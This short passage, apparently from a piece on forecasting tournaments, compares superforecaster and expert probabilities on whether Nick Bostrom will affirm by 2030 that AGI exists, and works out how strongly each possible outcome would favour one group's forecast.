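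The next large batch of tournament questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.
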